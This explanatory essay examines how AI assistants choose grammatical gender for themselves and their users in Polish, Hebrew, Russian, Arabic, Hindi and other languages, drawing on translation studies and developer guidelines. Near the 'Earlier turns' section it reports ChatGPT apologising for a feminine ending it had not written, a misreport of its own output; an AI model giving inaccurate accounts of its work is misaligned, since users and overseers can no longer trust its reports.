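# How an AI assistant should grammatically gender itself and its users

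## Where grammar forces an assistant to choose a gender

Many languages sort nouns into grammatical genders, often including masculine and feminine, and other words in the sentence change form to match. In languages such as Polish, Hebrew, Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, words also change form to match the gender of the speaker or listener, so speakers often cannot say "I checked" or "are you ready" without choosing a masculine or feminine form.

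AI assistants, conversational programs such as ChatGPT, have to follow the same grammar as people. An assistant has no gender, and it often does not know the user's. Its developers and the people they pay to write and grade model answers still need a rule for which gendered form it should use, and native speakers disagree about what that rule should be. The problem is common, though easy to miss in English. Corbett's *Number of Genders*, a chapter of the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, found a gender system in 112 of 256 sampled languages. Hindi, Spanish, Russian and Arabic all have one. Corbett counts English too, though only because of "he" and "she".

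### Agreement, and three things called gender

English verbs agree with their subjects in number, so "the dog sleeps" becomes "the dogs sleep". Gender agreement works the same way. In Corbett's Russian examples, which all use the verb for "lay", a magazine *ležal* on a table, a book *ležala* and a letter *ležalo*. The endings differ only because "magazine" is masculine, "book" feminine and "letter" neuter. Corbett uses such agreement as the test of whether a language has gender. Kanuri, spoken in Nigeria, has separate words for "boy" and "girl", but no other word changes to match them, so it has no grammatical gender.

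Grammatical agreement matters for an assistant when a verb, an adjective or a participle (a verb form that works like an adjective, such as "mistaken") changes form to match the gender of the person it describes.

The word "gender" covers three things here. The first is the gender of nouns for objects, which is fixed for each noun. In Spanish, a table is feminine (*la mesa*) and a desk is masculine (*el despacho*). *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* (Gygax, Elmiger et al., 2019) describes such assignments as mostly arbitrary. The second is the gender marked on words about a person, which the speaker has to choose each time. For example, a delighted Spanish speaker says *encantado* or *encantada*. The third is a person's own gender, which is a fact about the person, not the language.

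A word's grammatical gender can differ from the gender of the person it describes. The German word for "girl", *Mädchen*, is neuter, and the French *personne*, "person", stays feminine when the person is a man. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019), a study of how software links pronouns to people, warns against inferring social gender from linguistic categories, because the two do not map one to one. It also sets out the principle of self-determination, that each person is the "ultimate authority" on their own gender. The grammatical gender of nouns for things doesn't help an assistant choose its own gender either. In Spanish, the same program can be called an *inteligencia artificial*, which is feminine, or a *modelo de lenguaje*, which is masculine.

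### One exchange in three languages

An assistant that has found its own mistake and is about to move on might say, "I checked and I was wrong. Are you ready?" In English, no word in these sentences depends on anyone's gender. The table gives the masculine form before each slash and the feminine form after it.

| Language | The exchange | Word for word | Changes with the speaker | Changes with the user |
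|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | *Sprawdziłem/sprawdziłam i myliłem/myliłam się. Jesteś gotowy/gotowa?* | checked-I and erred-I oneself. are-you ready? | *sprawdziłem/-łam*, *myliłem/-łam* | *gotowy/gotowa* |
| Hebrew | *Badakti ve-ta'iti. Ata/at mukhan/mukhana?* | checked-I and-erred-I. you ready? | none | *ata/at*, *mukhan/mukhana* |
| Spanish | *Lo comprobé y estaba equivocado/equivocada. ¿Estás listo/lista?* | it checked-I and was-I mistaken. are-you ready? | *equivocado/-a* | *listo/lista* |

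Polish leaves an assistant the least room to avoid choosing a gender. It usually drops the pronoun *ja*, "I", and a single past-tense verb ending marks both person and gender. The University of Washington teaching handout *Czas przeszły* lists these endings as *-łem* or *-łam* for "I" and *-łeś* or *-łaś* for "you" (a neuter *-łom* also exists, though speakers rarely use it). The verb therefore marks the assistant's gender when the assistant says "I" and the user's gender when it says "you". Polite Polish also marks the user's gender by replacing "you" with *pan*, "sir", or *pani*, "madam".

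In Hebrew, whether an assistant must choose a gender for itself depends on the tense. The past-tense ending for "I", *-ti*, is the same for everybody, so an assistant can admit past errors without choosing a gender. In the present tense it has to choose, because "I am checking" is *ani bodek* for a man and *ani bodeket* for a woman. Addressing the user is harder, since both the pronoun and the adjective change with the user's gender.

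In Spanish, the verbs show person but not gender, while the words for "mistaken" and "ready" force a choice. The assistant could have written *me equivoqué*, "I made a mistake", which has nearly the same meaning and shows no gender. How often grammar forces a choice therefore depends partly on how the writer phrases the sentence.

### Where the marking falls

Siewierska, in *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns*, surveyed 378 languages and found only 20 that mark gender on a word for "I", "we" or "you". Hebrew and Arabic, which have masculine and feminine forms of "you", belong to this small minority. Most of the languages below instead mark gender on the verbs and adjectives around the pronoun.

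| Language | Speaker's gender shows on | User's gender shows on | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | past tense, adjectives | past tense, adjectives, polite *pan/pani* | present tense |
| Russian | past tense (*napisal/napisala*, "wrote"), adjectives | the same, with informal *ty* | present tense; past tense with polite *vy* |
| Hebrew | present tense (*oved/ovedet*, "work"), adjectives | "you", verbs in every tense, adjectives | "I" with past and future verbs |
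| Arabic | participles and adjectives (*dhāhib/dhāhiba*, "going") | "you", verbs, participles, adjectives | "I" and its verbs |
| Hindi | many verb forms (*jāntā/jāntī hūn*, "I know") | many verb forms (*karte/kartī hain*, "you do") | past transitive verbs; some adjectives |
| Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Romanian | adjectives, some participles | adjectives, some participles | verb endings |
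| German | nouns such as "teacher" | nouns such as "teacher" | verbs; adjectives after "am" or "are" |
| Finnish, Turkish | nothing | nothing | verbs, adjectives, pronouns |
| Japanese | choice of word for "I", some sentence endings | nothing obligatory | verbs, adjectives |
| Thai | choice of word for "I", polite particle | nothing obligatory | verbs, adjectives |

*Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation* (Moryossef, Aharoni and Goldberg, 2019) collects pairs of first-person sentences from native speakers of Romance and Slavic languages. Depending on the speaker's gender, "I am patient" is *je suis patient* or *patiente* in French, and "I was called" is *eu fui chamado* or *chamada* in Portuguese. The paper is about translation from English, where the same difficulty arises. A translator of "I love language" into Hebrew must choose a gender for the speaker, which adds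 information that the English does not contain.

Hindi verbs sometimes show the speaker's gender, which *Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted* (2023), a study of machine translation, illustrates with *jāntā* and *jāntī*. But when the subject carries a case marker (a small word or ending that shows its role in the sentence), the verb agrees with the object instead, as *Hindi Question Generation Using Dependency Structures* (2019) explains. "I checked" is *maine jāñch kī*, with a feminine verb whoever is speaking, because *jāñch*, "check", is a feminine noun. "I was wrong" does mark the speaker's gender, with *thā* or *thī*, while "Are you ready?", *kyā āp taiyār hain?*, marks no one's gender. A reviewer who flagged every feminine verb ending in an assistant's Hindi would therefore flag many that have nothing to do with the assistant.

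Arabic spelling hides some of the choices. *User-Centric Gender Rewriting* (Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor, 2022) points out that writers normally omit the signs for short vowels, so "you played" is spelled the same whether it is read as *laʿibta*, said to a man, or *laʿibti*, said to a woman. Similarly, "I drink" in Hebrew is spelled the same whether it is read as *shote* (masculine) or *shota* (feminine). A text assistant can leave the vowel to the reader, but a voice assistant has to pronounce one. Visibly gendered words are still common in conversation. In the paper's corpus of 80,326 sentences from film subtitles, 54 per cent of sentences contained at least one gendered word for a person, though such words made up under 10 per cent of all words. Explanatory prose about tax law or cooking probably has fewer.

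Languages are usually classified by how their nouns handle gender, which doesn't reliably predict when an assistant must choose one. Gygax and colleagues group German with French, Spanish and Czech, and its nouns do fit there. *How to make a difference*, a study of gender-fair wording, gives *Lehrer* for a male teacher and *Lehrerin* for a female one. But *Bist du bereit?* ("Are you ready?") is the same for every user, and an assistant can say a lot in German before it has to call itself or the user by a noun. Finnish and Turkish speakers can state a gender with a word such as Turkish *erkek* ("man"), but the grammar never requires it. In Finnish, "I checked and I was wrong. Are you ready?" is *Tarkistin ja olin väärässä. Oletko valmis?*, whatever the gender of the speaker or the user.

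An assistant faces a choice of gender even in Japanese and Thai, which have no gender agreement, although Corbett does not count differences that depend on the speaker's sex as grammatical gender. Japanese has many words for "I". In *Inter(sectional) Alia(s)*, Fujii, Seaborn and colleagues (2025) describe *boku* as masculine, *atashi* as feminine and *watashi* as the most neutral, though children treat even *watashi* as a girls' word. When ChatGPT used *boku* in text in an earlier experiment of theirs, over 90 per cent of judgements were "masculine". With *watashi*, about 20 per cent were "feminine" and 10 per cent "masculine". An assistant can easily avoid this choice by leaving "I" out, as Japanese speakers mostly do. In 330 minutes of recorded conversation that Fujii and colleagues cite, speakers dropped about 84.5 per cent of the first-person subjects they could have used.

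Some Japanese sentence endings also carry gender associations, though *ne* and *yo* are mostly neutral. *Is Japanese gendered language used on Twitter?* (2020) cites research showing that speakers do not always follow these norms. Thai speakers mark politeness with a particle at the end of a sentence. *The Annotation Guideline of LST20 Corpus* (2020), a manual for labelling Thai text, lists *khrap* as masculine and *kha* as feminine. The choice depends on the speaker's gender, not the listener's. Leaving the particle out avoids the choice but makes the sentence less polite.

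### The forms on offer

A writer who does not know the user's gender can handle "are you ready?" in Spanish in four ways.

*¿Estás listo?* uses the **generic masculine**, the masculine form used for a person of unknown gender or a mixed group. Hebrew speakers use it too. In *Female Citizens and Male Citizens of Israel!*, the columnist Philologos (2023) gives the example of a speaker asking a hall of men and women *ha'im atem shom'im oti?* ("do you hear me?"), with a masculine pronoun and verb. But Gygax and colleagues report that readers in experiments have trouble taking masculine nouns to include women.

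A **neutral rewording** uses standard grammar to rephrase a sentence so that no word marks a person's gender. In Spanish, an assistant can ask *¿Empezamos?* ("shall we start?") or say *me equivoqué* ("I made a mistake"). In Polish, "I will ask" can be the masculine *będę pytał* or the feminine *będę pytała*, but also *będę pytać*, which has no gender.

*¿Estás listo/a?* is a **double form**, which gives both the masculine and the feminine, in full or with a slash, dot or bracket. Philologos was writing about a spoken example from February 2023, when Israel's president, Yitzhak Herzog, opened a televised address with *ezraḥiyot v'ezraḥey yisra'el*, "female citizens and male citizens of Israel". Menachem Begin had used only the masculine in 1948. The device is old. French writers commonly paired *auteurs et autrices*, male and female authors, until the seventeenth century, according to Gygax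 and colleagues, and grammarians began promoting the German masculine as covering both sexes only in the early twentieth century.

*¿Estás liste?* is a **reformed form**, meaning a new ending, letter, sign or pronoun that people have devised to cover all genders. The German asterisk in Lehrer\*in and the Swedish pronoun *hen* are other examples. Much of the attention has gone to pronouns. *Beyond She and He*, a review of research on them, treats third-person pronouns as especially relevant because so many languages mark gender there. New third-person pronouns help an assistant write about other people, but they do very little when it speaks about itself or to the user, since "I" and singular "you" were already neutral in Polish and Spanish and the endings mark gender instead.

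### Two questions for a written rule

A rule for an assistant has to cover **self-reference**, what the assistant says about itself in the first person, and **address**, what it says to or about the user in the second person. The grammatical genders used for the two are independent. Alhafni and colleagues therefore built their Arabic system to take one gender for the speaker and one for the listener, and it can rewrite a sentence into any of the four combinations. The Polish exchange above also has four versions.

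In 2019, Moryossef and colleagues showed a crude way to control how Google Translate marks the speaker and the audience in Hebrew. They put "She said to them:" before each line of a stand-up routine by Sarah Silverman, translated the result, and cut off the translated prefix. The share of feminine verbs with "I" rose to nearly that of the human translation, and "to them" brought the use of plural "you" closer too. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with the human translation, rose from 18.67 to 20.97. Part of that gain was unrelated to gender, since "He said:" also raised the score, to 19.2.

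The two questions can have different answers because a user has a gender to get right or wrong, while an assistant does not. Dawidek (2026), in *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish*, observes that an AI has no body and no gender but must still choose in Polish between the masculine *zrobiłem* and the feminine *zrobiłam*, "I did". Neither form is false for the assistant in the way that the wrong one would be for a woman or a man. A form can still be a bad choice if it clashes with the assistant's name or voice, changes halfway through a conversation, or gives users an impression that the developer did not intend. But a developer can weigh all of this once, before any conversation begins.

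The user, by contrast, usually has a gender, and the assistant can get it wrong. Suppose someone asks in Polish how to cook rice and gives no clue to their gender. Calling them *gotowy*, the masculine "ready", is a **gender assumption**, because it marks the user's gender when nothing in the context states it. If the user has already written *zrobiłam*, the feminine "I did", then replying with *zrobiłeś*, the masculine "you did", is a **gender mistake**, because it contradicts the context. Cao and Daumé describe misgendering as a harm to transgender people and to others. They also note that some people are neither male nor female or experience no gender at all, and both standard forms may be wrong for them.

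**Mirroring** means that the assistant copies the user's gendered forms when it speaks about itself, which makes its gender depend on the user's. If a woman writes *zrobiłam*, the assistant answers with *sprawdziłam*, although her gender is evidence only about how to address her.

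## What assistants do when no rule has been set

An assistant without a rule about gender still writes gendered endings, because its language model learned from text full of them. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, given the conversation so far, and the software picks one. This procedure doesn't require the assistant to choose a gender first.

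In Polish, "I checked" is *sprawdziłem* in the masculine and *sprawdziłam* in the feminine, so after *sprawdził-* the model has to choose between *-em* and *-am*. Suppose, as an invented example, that it gives the masculine ending a probability of 70 per cent and the feminine 30. Software that always picks the most likely token will write the masculine every time. Software that picks randomly in proportion to the probabilities will write the feminine in about three replies out of ten. The same mild lean can therefore produce either a fixed habit or inconsistency, depending on a setting that has nothing to do with gender.

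Real tokens do not match grammatical units so neatly. Dawidek compared three tokenizers (programs that cut text into tokens), two from OpenAI and one from the Polish model Bielik, and found that they cut words according to how often sequences of letters occur. In one of her examples, *ustanawiamy* ("we establish") becomes *ustan-aw-iam-y*, which splits the ending *-my* that marks "we". She suspects that such cuts make it harder for a model to keep a stable grammatical "I". But she examined tokenizers, not conversations, and a model can learn to assemble the right ending from several pieces.

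An assistant's choice of gendered form plausibly depends on how often each form occurs in the training text, the topic, the user's own gendered forms, and what the assistant has already written in the conversation. Researchers have measured some of these effects, mostly in translations and in nouns for people. Direct tests of how assistants gender themselves in Hebrew, Russian, Hindi or Arabic are hard to find, and much of the explanation for how they do so is therefore still conjecture.

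### The masculine default

Other things being equal, a model will more often produce the form it has seen more often. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025), a study of how to train models to write gender-inclusive Polish, calls Polish an "androcentric language" and cites earlier work in which models trained on Polish text reproduced its masculine patterns. The study deals with words for people, such as feminine job titles. The gender of an assistant's "I" depends instead on how often the masculine *-łem* occurs in the training text compared with the feminine *-łam*, and the balance there could be quite different, since women also write reviews, forum posts and diaries.

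The closest measurement of a default gender for "I" comes from translation. *Gender and bias in Amazon review translations* (Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski, 2024) compares five Croatian and five Russian translations of each of 196 English product reviews, 14 from each of 14 product categories. For each language, professional translators wrote one set, translation students wrote another, and two machine translation systems and ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, produced the other three. Only two of the reviews gave any sign of who had written them, and the translators received no instructions about gender. ChatGPT's prompt was simply "translate into Croatian" or "translate into Russian".

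About two thirds of the translated reviews contained a word that showed the writer's gender. Among these, the masculine dominated in both languages and in all five sets of translations, and more strongly in the machine translations than in the human ones. Although most of the human translators were women, they too chose the masculine more often than the feminine.

| Translators | Language | Reviews translated | Masculine "I" | Feminine "I" |
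|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional men | Croatian | 50 | 44.0% | 34.0% |
| Professional women | Croatian | 146 | 39.7% | 28.8% |
| Professional men | Russian | 20 | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| Professional women | Russian | 176 | 45.4% | 18.2% |
| Student men | Croatian | 51 | 54.9% | 17.6% |
| Student women | Croatian | 145 | 40.7% | 25.5% |
| Student women | Russian | 196 | 46.4% | 39.8% |

The remaining reviews either showed no gender or combined forms. Male students working into Croatian used the masculine more than their female classmates, but that comparison is based on 51 reviews, and the professionals showed no such pattern in Russian. More likely, both men and women treat the masculine as the form for an "I" whose gender they don't know, much as they use a generic masculine for "a reader" or "a customer".

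Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski describe the machines as intensifying a bias that the human translations already had. Picking the likeliest token could produce exactly this effect, by turning a modest majority in the training text into a near-uniform habit, though the study did not test that explanation. ChatGPT's Russian was the extreme case, with the feminine in only 0.5 per cent of the gendered reviews. (That figure is probably a little low, because ChatGPT used the feminine in Russian for both of the reviews that a woman had evidently written, and two reviews out of 196 are already 1 per cent.)

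With the same kind of prompt in Croatian, the same model often wrote double forms, such as *dobio/la* for "received", which were rare among the other translators in the study. Croatian and Russian are related and mark the speaker's gender in much the same places, yet the model's output differed, so developers can't assume that an assistant's habits in one language hold in another. ChatGPT also handled the two reviews by women worse in Croatian. It put one in the masculine and mixed feminine and double forms in the other, while every human translator used the feminine for both.

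These results show how a 2023 model handled an "I" that referred to a human customer. An assistant speaking for itself might behave differently, especially if its developer trained it on thousands of sample replies in which it uses one gender for itself. The French research has a similar limit. Ducel, André and colleagues (2025) built the MascuLead leaderboard to compare models on gender bias in inflected languages, but it relies on a method designed for texts such as cover letters, where the "I" is an imaginary job applicant.

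### The pull of the topic

The reviews also suggest that the subject of a text influences the gender of its "I". Human translators put almost all the beauty reviews in the feminine, and the next most feminine categories were "home and kitchen" and "toys and games". They used the feminine for no review of a musical instrument. For books and mobile phones, between 25 and 35 per cent of the human translations were feminine, but very few or none of the machine translations were. The machine translations of beauty reviews were about evenly split, an unusually high feminine share for machines. Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski draw no hard conclusions about particular products, because each category had only 14 reviews and not all of them were gendered. Still, the difference between beauty products and musical instruments is large and matches a familiar stereotype.

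In Krytyka Polityczna's *What gender is ChatGPT?*, the Polish journalist Karolina Drożdż describes a similar case, this time with ChatGPT speaking for itself. When she asked for help choosing a cosmetic, it used the feminine to offer to help her pick specific creams. (In Polish, "for me to help" is *żebym pomógł* from a man and *żebym pomogła* from a woman.) Drożdż asked why it wrote in the feminine when it had no gender. ChatGPT answered that it chose forms to suit the context, and that Polish often associates feminine forms "with helping and advising". When she asked where the masculine would fit better, it named "neutral or technical" situations and topics in science or technology.

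Drożdż concludes that the model changes its identity with the topic, a woman for beauty tips and a man for science. Her conversation is consistent with that but can't establish it, because she reports only one exchange, with no matching request about, say, a graphics card. She also doesn't quote her own first message. If it contained a feminine verb about herself, as a Polish woman's message easily might, the assistant could have been mirroring her rather than reacting to the creams. Telling these explanations apart would take many runs of the same request, varying the product and the gender of the user's verb endings separately.

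ChatGPT's explanation adds little to the evidence. A model explains its own behaviour the way it produces any other text, by continuing the conversation plausibly, and it has no record of why one ending got a higher probability than another. A Polish speaker might answer that "feminine forms suit advice", so a model trained on Polish text could write the same thing whether or not it describes the cause. ChatGPT only stated a preference for the masculine on technical topics, and Drożdż does not report it switching.

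### The user's own forms

A model predicts its reply from text that includes the user's messages, so the grammatical forms in those messages can reappear in the reply. The most detailed measurement of this concerns French nouns. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2026) tested how often six models use generic masculines, such as *les étudiants* for students of any gender, when they answer everyday requests.

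Doyen and Todirascu took requests from four existing collections and removed those that referred to particular people. One experiment used 10,000 requests with no generic masculine, and the other used 4,556 that contained one. To find the forms in the replies, they compiled a list of 16,652 French nouns for people. GPT-4o mini then checked each match in context, because a word like *facteur* can mean either a postman or a factor. They tested this check on 500 passages using kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.944 between two human annotators and 0.855 between GPT-4o mini and the human labels.

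When the request contained no generic masculine, 27.57 per cent of replies used one, compared with 78.55 per cent when the request did contain one. Much of this difference arises because many replies in the first experiment, such as those to a request about cooking, mentioned no people. Among the replies that did mention people, roughly 69 to 76 per cent contained a generic masculine even though the user had not used one.

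A fairer comparison is the share of nouns for people that are generic masculines. Across the six models, that share was 54 to 59 per cent in the first experiment and 77 to 80 per cent in the second. The share of neutral nouns such as *personne* fell from 15–18 per cent to 5–9 per cent. The user's wording therefore still seems to matter, but by about 20 percentage points instead of 50. Some of that difference could be repetition, since a reply to a question about *étudiants* will naturally use the word again.

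The comparison with human writers is less clear than the paper's title suggests. In two collections of human-written answers, generic masculines made up 61 and 65 per cent of the nouns for people, more than for any of the models in the first experiment. But in one of the human collections, a smaller share of answers contained at least one generic masculine than for any model. Double and reformed forms made up less than 1 per cent of nouns for people in both human and model answers. None of the models used new pronouns such as *iel* except to explain them. The six models, which include Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B, all date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures for current assistants may differ.

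The wording of a prompt can also affect the content of the response. *Prompting LLM with gender-inclusive language* reports a test in which five models named celebrities in 44,100 French texts. The models named more women and non-binary people when prompted in inclusive French than when prompted in the masculine.

Neither French experiment tested for mirroring. Dawidek writes that models often mirror the user in Polish, or switch between genders, and that a Polish reader takes such a switch as a change in who appears to be speaking, not just a change in style. She offers this as an interpretation. Her data are words and short texts split into tokens, and she says that testing the claim would take a separate study of long conversations.

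A model could plausibly learn to mirror the user's gender from text with a single writer. In a blog post or a diary, all the first-person endings normally refer to the same person, so a recent *zrobiłam* makes another feminine ending likelier. A model that applied this pattern in a conversation would copy the user's endings. But novels, interviews and film subtitles contain many exchanges between a man and a woman in which each keeps to their own forms, and a model trained on enough of those should learn to keep two speakers apart. Which pattern a model follows probably depends on the model and on how its developer has trained it to converse.

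### Earlier turns

An assistant's earlier replies are also part of the text it continues, so once it has used a gendered form, such as the feminine *sprawdziłam*, it will probably keep that gender. A nearly random first choice could then last for the whole conversation, and two users who ask the same question could get replies in different genders.

The translated reviews offer some indirect support. The ordinary translation systems sometimes mixed genders within a single review, giving the same customer a feminine form of "received" and a masculine form of "upset". ChatGPT never mixed masculine and feminine forms, although it sometimes combined a double form with one or the other. Many translation systems process each sentence separately, without access to the endings they have already produced, which may explain the difference. However, a review is much shorter than a long conversation,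 and its "I" refers to one person throughout.

Even an explicit instruction may not keep the gender stable. In *Complaint Regarding Role Logic Violation in ChatGPT (Plus Subscription)*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes having ChatGPT play a female character in Russian. When it reported the result of a search, it used the masculine *nashol* ("found"). It may have returned to its usual form because reporting search results is closer to its usual work than to the character's speech. The user says ChatGPT then apologised for writing the feminine *nashla*, which it had not done. This is a single complaint, but it is also an example of a model misreporting its own grammatical endings.

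### What developers have published

Companies' public statements about gender have mostly concerned what other people should call their assistants. *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021), a study of how people perceive voice assistants, notes that Apple's editorial guidelines told developers not to use "she", "him" or "her" for Siri. Google advised developers to avoid gendering the features they built for its Assistant. The assistants' answers matched this policy. In April 2021, Alexa answered "What's your gender?" with "As an AI, I don't have a gender".

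An assistant writing in English can avoid nearly all gendered language by not using "he" or "she". Hebrew present-tense verbs are marked for gender, so an assistant using one to describe itself has to choose masculine or feminine, even if it has just said it is neither.

In the document it calls Claude's constitution, Anthropic explains that it refers to its assistant, Claude, as "it" in "a special sense, reflecting the new kind of entity that Claude is", according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. The company adds that this may not be the right choice and that Claude could come to prefer another form. This explanation is about English and doesn't carry over well to languages with a neuter. Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski note that Croatian and Russian speakers keep the neuter for objects, and that using it for a person sounds awkward and possibly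 offensive. A developer might decide that an assistant is enough of an object for the neuter to fit, but can't infer this from the use of "it" in an English document.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out rules for the company's models and gives each instruction a level of authority, which determines who can override it. The company revised the document on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise the changes, which include guidance on teenagers, on false premises and on being clear about what a model can do, but the summary does not mention grammatical gender. An older passage may cover it, and the company may also have unpublished rules, since OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document does not record every internal policy distinction.

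The same article describes how OpenAI handles this kind of choice. A default is the assistant's "best guess" when neither the user nor the developer has stated a preference, and writing defaults down makes behaviour more predictable. Some defaults can be overridden only by an explicit request. Others, which OpenAI calls guidelines and uses for matters such as tone, can also be overridden by hints in the context. A rule on self-reference could be of either kind, and the choice would affect mirroring. If "use the masculine for yourself" were a guideline, the assistant might treat a user's writing *zrobiłam* about herself as a hint to switch to the feminine, unless the rule said that a user's own endings are evidence only about the user.

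## The case for giving the assistant one fixed gender

The simplest way to end these inconsistencies is to have the assistant refer to itself in one gender, whatever the topic and whoever the user is. In Polish, it would then always use the masculine *sprawdziłem* or always use the feminine *sprawdziłam* for "I checked".

### What a fixed gender gains

Assistants that carry out tasks use many past-tense verbs to report what they did. In Polish, "I checked the file, found the error and fixed it" is *Sprawdziłem plik, znalazłem błąd i go poprawiłem*, and all three verbs have gendered endings. An assistant with a fixed gender can write this sentence as a Polish speaker normally would, while one that must avoid gendering itself has to find another construction for each verb, in this report and in later ones.

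A fixed gender also keeps the assistant from seeming to become someone else mid-conversation. Dawidek notes that an unstable "I" is noticeable sooner in Polish than in languages whose first person needs no gender agreement. Fixing the gender rules out both mirroring the user's gender and switching by topic, such as using the feminine for cosmetics and the masculine for science.

Reviewers can easily check whether the assistant uses a fixed gender. If that gender is feminine, then the Polish masculine form *znalazłem* ("I found") is an error whenever the assistant writes it about itself. An annotator can mark it without considering the topic, the user's gender or the earlier replies. Developers can also use the same gender for the assistant in all their sample replies, so that training consistently teaches the model one set of forms.

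Companies already fix much of an assistant's character. Amazon's *The Alexa Personality*, for example, specifies that Alexa should be humble, witty and kind, but not bubbly or sarcastic. Grammatical gender is another such trait, and if the product has a woman's name and voice, listeners will expect feminine endings.

Giving the assistant one fixed gender has little downside for anyone who accepts that neither the masculine nor the feminine form is false for a thing without a gender. Someone who thinks software shouldn't sound like a man or a woman will object to both.

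### Three ways to choose it

One option is the masculine, because it is the unmarked form, which speakers already use generically for "a reader". It would also take little work to adopt, since models already tend to use it. But the masculine has a weaker claim to be the default for "I" than for nouns, because speakers normally know their own gender. Poles have heard *zrobiłem* ("I did") from men and *zrobiłam* from women all their lives. The women who translated product reviews into Croatian and Russian used the masculine for an unknown "I" more often than the feminine, but in fewer than half of the reviews.

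A developer could instead follow the gender of the noun the assistant uses for itself. But that gender varies between nouns and languages, so this approach is less principled than it looks.

| Language | "Model" | "Intelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | *model*, masculine | *inteligencja*, feminine |
| Russian | *model'*, feminine | *intellekt*, masculine |
| Hebrew | *model*, masculine | *bina*, feminine |
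| Arabic | *namūdhaj*, masculine | *dhakāʾ*, masculine |

If an assistant took its gender from the noun it uses for itself, "language model" would make it masculine in Polish and feminine in Russian, and "artificial intelligence" would do the reverse. The grammar of these languages doesn't require the verb to agree with that noun, however. A Polish man who calls himself an *osoba* ("person"), which is feminine, still says *zrobiłem* ("I did", masculine), because the verb after "I" agrees with the speaker. The noun can decide the matter when other reasons are evenly balanced, but it gives no strong reason to prefer either form.

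The gender can also come from the product's name, voice or persona (its designed character). This is the natural choice for a voice assistant, since listeners usually form an impression of the voice before they hear a gendered verb. It doesn't help with a text assistant whose name suggests no gender, and it helps little with a deliberately ambiguous voice such as Q. Q's Danish developers pitched it between 145 and 175 hertz, a range that people find hard to classify as male or female, according to Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project on gender in research and design. In Polish, Q would still have to use either the masculine *sprawdziłem* or the feminine *sprawdziłam* to say "I checked".

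These criteria can conflict within a single product. A developer might pick the masculine because the Polish noun *model* is masculine, and later add a voice mode with a female voice. Users would then hear what sounds like a woman saying *Sprawdziłem pani rezerwację*, "I checked your booking, madam". Most Poles would take that from a human speaker as either a slip or a statement about the speaker's identity, and the developer intended neither.

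The nearest experiment on such a mismatch is in Japanese, where the word for "I" can indicate the speaker's gender. In their 2025 study, Fujii and colleagues played 204 people short clips of three ChatGPT voices, which used various words for "I" or none. The voice affected listeners' judgments of gender most. With no word for "I", all but one listener classed Ember, the lowest voice, as masculine. But a clashing pronoun weakened the impression. When Juniper, which most listeners heard as feminine, used the masculine *boku*, fewer people classed it as feminine and more chose "masculine" or "ambiguous". Ember sounded more ambiguous with the feminine *atashi*, and eight people described that combination in terms related to sexuality, such as "gay".

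Japanese listeners may be unusually ready to accept a mismatch between an assistant's voice and its grammatical gender. As Fujii and colleagues explain, girls who call themselves by the masculine pronoun *boku* are a familiar type in Japanese popular culture, known as *boku-kko*. There is no such model for a woman's voice using masculine verbs in Polish, so it could sound stranger. A developer who wants one fixed gender should therefore match it to the voice wherever there is one, and use the other criteria only for text.

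### Assistants that already have a gender

The best-documented precedent is Alice (*Alisa*), the voice assistant of the Russian search company Yandex. Yandex released it on 10 October 2017, according to Global Voices' *Russians Are Receiving Some Uncanny Answers From Alisa* (2017). Alice has a woman's name and the voice of Tatyana Shitova, the actress who, as Yandex explains, dubbed the AI character Samantha in the Russian version of the film *Her*. On an English-language help page, Yandex tells users that they can "ask her to find information online".

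Alice's grammar matches its feminine name and voice. Morozova (2021), in *Speech Portrait of Voice Assistant "Alice"*, talked to Alice and transcribed the replies. When she asked whether it was beautiful, it answered *Ya krasivaya, no obstsennuyu leksiku ne lyublyu*, "I'm beautiful, but I don't like obscene language". A man would have said *krasivyy*. This is weak evidence on its own, because Morozova's question already contained the feminine adjective and Alice could have repeated it.

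A persona can also outlast the technology behind it, as Alice's did. In 2024 Yandex rebuilt the assistant on a large language model, YandexGPT 3, and kept the name. A model trained on ordinary Russian text may well default to masculine endings, so a company that makes such a change has to train the new model to use the old persona's endings.

Other Russian companies have started from a persona. Dubinina (2024), in *On the Issue of Virtual Onomastic Space*, a study of assistants' names, describes the three characters of Salute, the bank Sber's assistant. She uses masculine adjectives for the polite and erudite "Sber", and feminine ones for the businesslike Athena and the cheerful Joy. Joy addresses users with the informal *ty* for "you", while the other two use the polite *vy*. Tinkoff, another bank, called its assistant Oleg, a man's name. Names like these largely settle which verb endings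 the assistant uses.

There is much less evidence on how Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant inflect their own verbs in Russian, Hebrew, Arabic or Hindi. Siri and Google Assistant were in use in Russian by 2021, as Morozova notes, so their developers must have had to choose a grammatical gender. Some technology companies have claimed that their assistants are not gendered, but *Alexa, Google, Siri* points to design features that suggest otherwise.

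Chatbot voice modes make the precedent harder to follow, because one assistant now has several voices. ChatGPT had five when Fujii and colleagues prepared their clips in July 2024, including one that OpenAI had suspended. A fixed gender for ChatGPT would clash with some of these voices in any language that marks the speaker's gender.

### Service and expertise

The best-known objection to feminine assistants comes from UNESCO's 2019 report *I'd Blush if I Could*. Dubinina recounts that the title was Siri's answer to an indecent comment. According to the report, most voice assistants were "female exclusively or female by default" (quoted in Fujii and colleagues).

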